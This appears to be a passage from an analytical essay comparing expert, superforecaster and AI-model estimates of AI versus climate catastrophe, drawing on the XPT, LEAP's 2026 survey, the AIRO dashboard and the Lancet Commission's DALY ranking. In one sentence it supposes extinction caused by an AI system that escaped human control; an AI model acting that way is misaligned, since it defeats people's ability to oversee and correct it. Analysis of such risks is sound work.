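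Of the 22 questions, 20 were about emissions, crop yields, food prices, deaths from extreme weather, the Amazon and the cost of solar power. Five of these were about harvests, food prices and yearly deaths from heat, floods and drought in a hypothetical world 7°C warmer by 2100 than in 1880, which is far beyond most projections. The last two were about whether climate change would be a cause of human extinction by 2100 and by 2300. None of the 22 was about the death of a tenth of humanity.

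The combined forecast was a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2300, counting any extinction that would not have happened without climate change. Most of the forecasters thought extinction from any cause very unlikely, because people live in so many climates and some would find a way to survive. One noted that only warming above 6°C would make large areas deadly to mammals. Those who saw some risk mostly described climate change leading to wars in which people might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI. A few worried about runaway warming or collapsing ecosystems, and one argued that a society weakened by climate change might not survive a disaster it could otherwise have withstood, such as a volcanic eruption.

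Good Judgment's 1% for climate change doesn't show that superforecasters feared it more than AI, even though the XPT's figure for AI was only 0.38%. The first reason is how Good Judgment combined the answers. All but one of the forecasts for 2100 were between 0% and 1%, and the exception was 10%. Among the forecasts between 0% and 1%, the median was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. The XPT's 0.38% is also a median, and comparing the two makes AI nearly 700 times as likely as climate change to cause extinction. The exact ratio means little with numbers this small, but the comparison still suggests that superforecasters considered AI the greater extinction risk.

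Of the 26 people who gave forecasts for 2300, 21 said 1% or less, four said between 2% and 5%, and one said 55%. The median can't be above 1%, so the published 3% must be something closer to an average. In a simple average, the 55% forecast alone would add 2.1 percentage points.

Good Judgment's broad wording also raises its climate figure. Even so, 1% is implausibly high compared with the XPT superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction from all causes. For both figures to be right, climate change would have to be necessary in every extinction scenario. One of Good Judgment's forecasters thought it would be necessary in 5% to 30% of them, which would make the climate figure 0.05% to 0.3%.

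Another forecaster sketched the whole calculation, estimating the chance that each danger would cause extinction by 2100 and then the share of those cases in which climate change would be a necessary cause.

| Danger | Chance of extinction | Share that needs climate change | Extinction with climate change as a necessary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
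| Engineered pandemics | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unknown dangers | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Volcanoes and asteroids | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| **Total** | | | **0.048%** |

The forecaster offered these numbers as an illustration, and they leave out extinction by heat or famine alone. But they put AI and climate change on the same scale, which neither project's questions did. By these numbers, AI is about 20 times as likely as climate change to cause extinction, even counting climate change's part in wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

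## How the 2022 forecasts have held up, and the estimates of 2026

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the forecasts with what happened. These questions covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 remain untested, but they depend partly on how fast AI improves, which the forecasters badly misjudged.

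### Faster AI, slower clean technology

The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
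| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four results, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, because all four reflect the same surprise about language models, so their combined weight as evidence may be closer to that of a single result. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress.

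But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes, and the experts had expected 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount.

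The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate technology. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in either group did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula.

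### What the results imply about the long-run estimates

The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about the risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant. Participants who were better at predicting real events did not tend to give lower risks. This weakens one of the better arguments for the low AI estimates, which was that the participants who best predicted each other's forecasts gave lower risks.

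They did not give higher ones either, so the check doesn't show that the AI experts' 12% estimate for a catastrophe was right. It suggests that the superforecasters expected powerful AI too late, and that their 2.13% should probably be somewhat higher. How much higher is unclear, because much of the disagreement was about whether powerful AI would kill people on a huge scale, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is no evidence about that. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is no evidence either, since even the experts had put the chance of one by 2030 at only 0.35%.

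The climate results have even less bearing on catastrophe. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the 0.60 million tonnes that the experts expected machines to capture would have offset about 0.0015% of that. If clean technology stays behind schedule for decades, the world will warm more than the forecasters assumed. That would be a reason to raise an estimate of climate catastrophe, but the XPT did not produce one.

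More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those about global temperature and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would, and the experts gave 9%.

### LEAP's ninth survey

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used LEAP, its repeated survey, to ask a new set of experts about catastrophes. Some questions specified how fast AI would progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimates without a scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and those for the two scenarios come from its earlier summary of the survey.

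| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With rapid AI progress, their estimate for 2100 rose to 15%.

The estimated AI risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If LEAP's experts are underestimating AI progress as the XPT's experts did, their 5% estimate gives too little weight to the rapid scenario, and their own answers imply a risk closer to 10%.

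Some respondents doubted that any AI disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because smaller disasters would lead governments to step in first. The experts do expect smaller disasters, and gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, most likely through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks. They gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by the same year, which suggests that they expect about one in thirty futures with a serious AI disaster to include a catastrophic one.

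Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because both models had already been released. A government that acts only after release may be too late if people can copy or misuse a dangerous model within days.

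The institute's summary reports catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it is unclear whether superforecasters are still less worried than experts about an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about the smaller disaster, putting its probability at 70%. They evidently don't think AI is harmless, but they may still think, as they did in 2022, that it is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

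The summary lists no question about climate change, but it gives AI's share of the total risk, which limits how large climate change's share can be. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid. That leaves at most 33% for climate change, so someone with that view must think AI at least about twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. To equal that, climate change would need to account for 43% of the remaining risk, or 30% of the total, which is three times its highest recent share on Metaculus. These limits are approximate because a catastrophe can have more than one cause.

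### Why 12% and 5% are not a trend

The AI experts in the XPT gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% four years later. The two groups are too different for this drop to show that experts have become less worried. The XPT figure comes from about 30 AI specialists. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. The mix may differ in the ninth survey, but a panel built this way will include many people who do not work on AI systems.

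A change in the mix of respondents can lower the median even if no one changes their mind. For example, if 30 specialists all say 12% and 60 economists all say 2%, the median is 12% for the specialists alone and 2% for the whole group.

XPT participants argued with each other for months, while LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP also used narrower wording than the XPT for when AI counts as the cause.

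The apparent fall in the estimates also depends on which end date is used. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the XPT's specialists gave a probability of 0.35% in 2022, and LEAP's experts gave 0.3% in 2026, when nearly half of the time had passed without one. The estimated risk per remaining year has therefore risen. Establishing a real trend would require asking the same people the same question again, which LEAP is well suited to do because it is a repeated survey.

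### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), replaces the human panel with four AI models. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

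| | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' estimates of the long-run risks are two to three times the experts'. AI is the main danger in the models' forecasts, and its figure for 2100 is about 65% of the figure for any cause. AIRO's list of risks includes AI, biological and cyber threats but not climate change. A climate question would be easy to add because, as the institute points out, AI forecasters can answer large numbers of questions without tiring.

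The models' record is the best reason to take them seriously. In July 2026 an AI model reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench. The models also respond to news much faster than a panel that meets a few times a year. AIRO can also test how the risk depends on AI progress. When each model's estimate was conditioned on faster progress over the next six months, set at its own 75th-percentile forecast, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This would raise the published figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

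But the record covers short-range questions, and in the XPT, accuracy on such questions was unrelated to views about 2100. Matching superforecasters is also only a modest reason for trust on this subject, because they assigned little probability to the progress AI actually made.

The models also disagree with each other. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two must have given between 4.5% and 7.5%, which puts Opus 5 well below the rest. Replacing one model could therefore change the median a lot. If another model that gave 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%, even if the actual risk had not changed. The institute chooses models by their capability scores, so new releases will keep changing the group. When the dashboard moves, it helps to check whether the models have changed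 before looking for a cause in the news.

The four models' estimates are also not independent, because two companies made all four models and the models can find the XPT and LEAP results through web searches. AIRO's 12.3% for 2100 is very close to the 12% from the XPT's AI specialists. That may be a coincidence, but either way it would be a mistake to count it as confirmation.

### The Lancet Commission's ranking

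The international Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health assessed AI and climate change together in 2026, though it did not forecast catastrophes. It presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October. It started with hundreds of possible threats and selected 17 that could greatly damage health by 2100 and that governments could realistically reduce.

The commission measured them in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the difference between the two is the loss that good policy could avoid. These are the results for six of the threats, from Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana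 antes de 2100* (2026).

| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

For comparison, the loss from COVID-19 was roughly 0.5 billion. The commission also arranged the threats in a pyramid. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that malicious AI and nuclear conflict are at the top, as the only two with "extinction potential" this century. Climate change is on the level below, with obesity, smoking and twelve others. The avoidable loss from AI is five and a half times that from climate change.

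Obesity's place in the table shows how much this measure differs from a forecast of catastrophe. Obesity will not kill a tenth of humanity in five years, but it harms so many people for so long that the total harm is enormous. The AI figure, by contrast, is large because the commission multiplied a very great harm by a small probability. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people and the certainty of killing 80 million over the century both come to 80 million expected deaths. A forecaster using the 10% threshold would put the probability of catastrophe at 1% in the first case and, if the deaths were spread out, at zero in the second.

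Readers also cannot calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the DALYs. The commission estimated that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths, or one death for every 70 DALYs. If the same ratio held for AI, 10.4 billion DALYs would be about 150 million deaths. That could represent a 1.8% chance of killing everyone alive today, an 18% chance of killing a tenth of them, or many smaller attacks.

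The commission's extinction odds for AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, are not new evidence either. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces them to the XPT, and they are its 2022 forecasts, rounded. Those forecasts cover every way AI might cause extinction, whereas the commission's category is malicious use. Extinction caused by a system that escaped human control without anyone intending harm would therefore fall outside the category, although the forecasts include it.

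Some people inside AI companies give much higher estimates. Anderson contrasts the 3% with the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and whose personal estimate is more than 10% within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25%, but it is less clear what outcome he meant. Anderson quotes him as referring to things going "really, really badly", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes the same figure as a chance of human extinction.

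The climate figure is probably too low. It compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C and counts only direct, currently measurable harms, such as those from extreme heat and air pollution. It leaves out drought, displacement and effects on mental health, according to Europa Press. A war that began with failed harvests would presumably count under conflict. The ratio of five and a half to one therefore partly reflects the commission's choice to include the worst imaginable outcome for AI but mostly measurable, everyday harm for climate change. The figure also stops at 2100, although climate losses would continue to accumulate. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, interprets the commission's findings as making climate breakdown a real extinction risk in later centuries.
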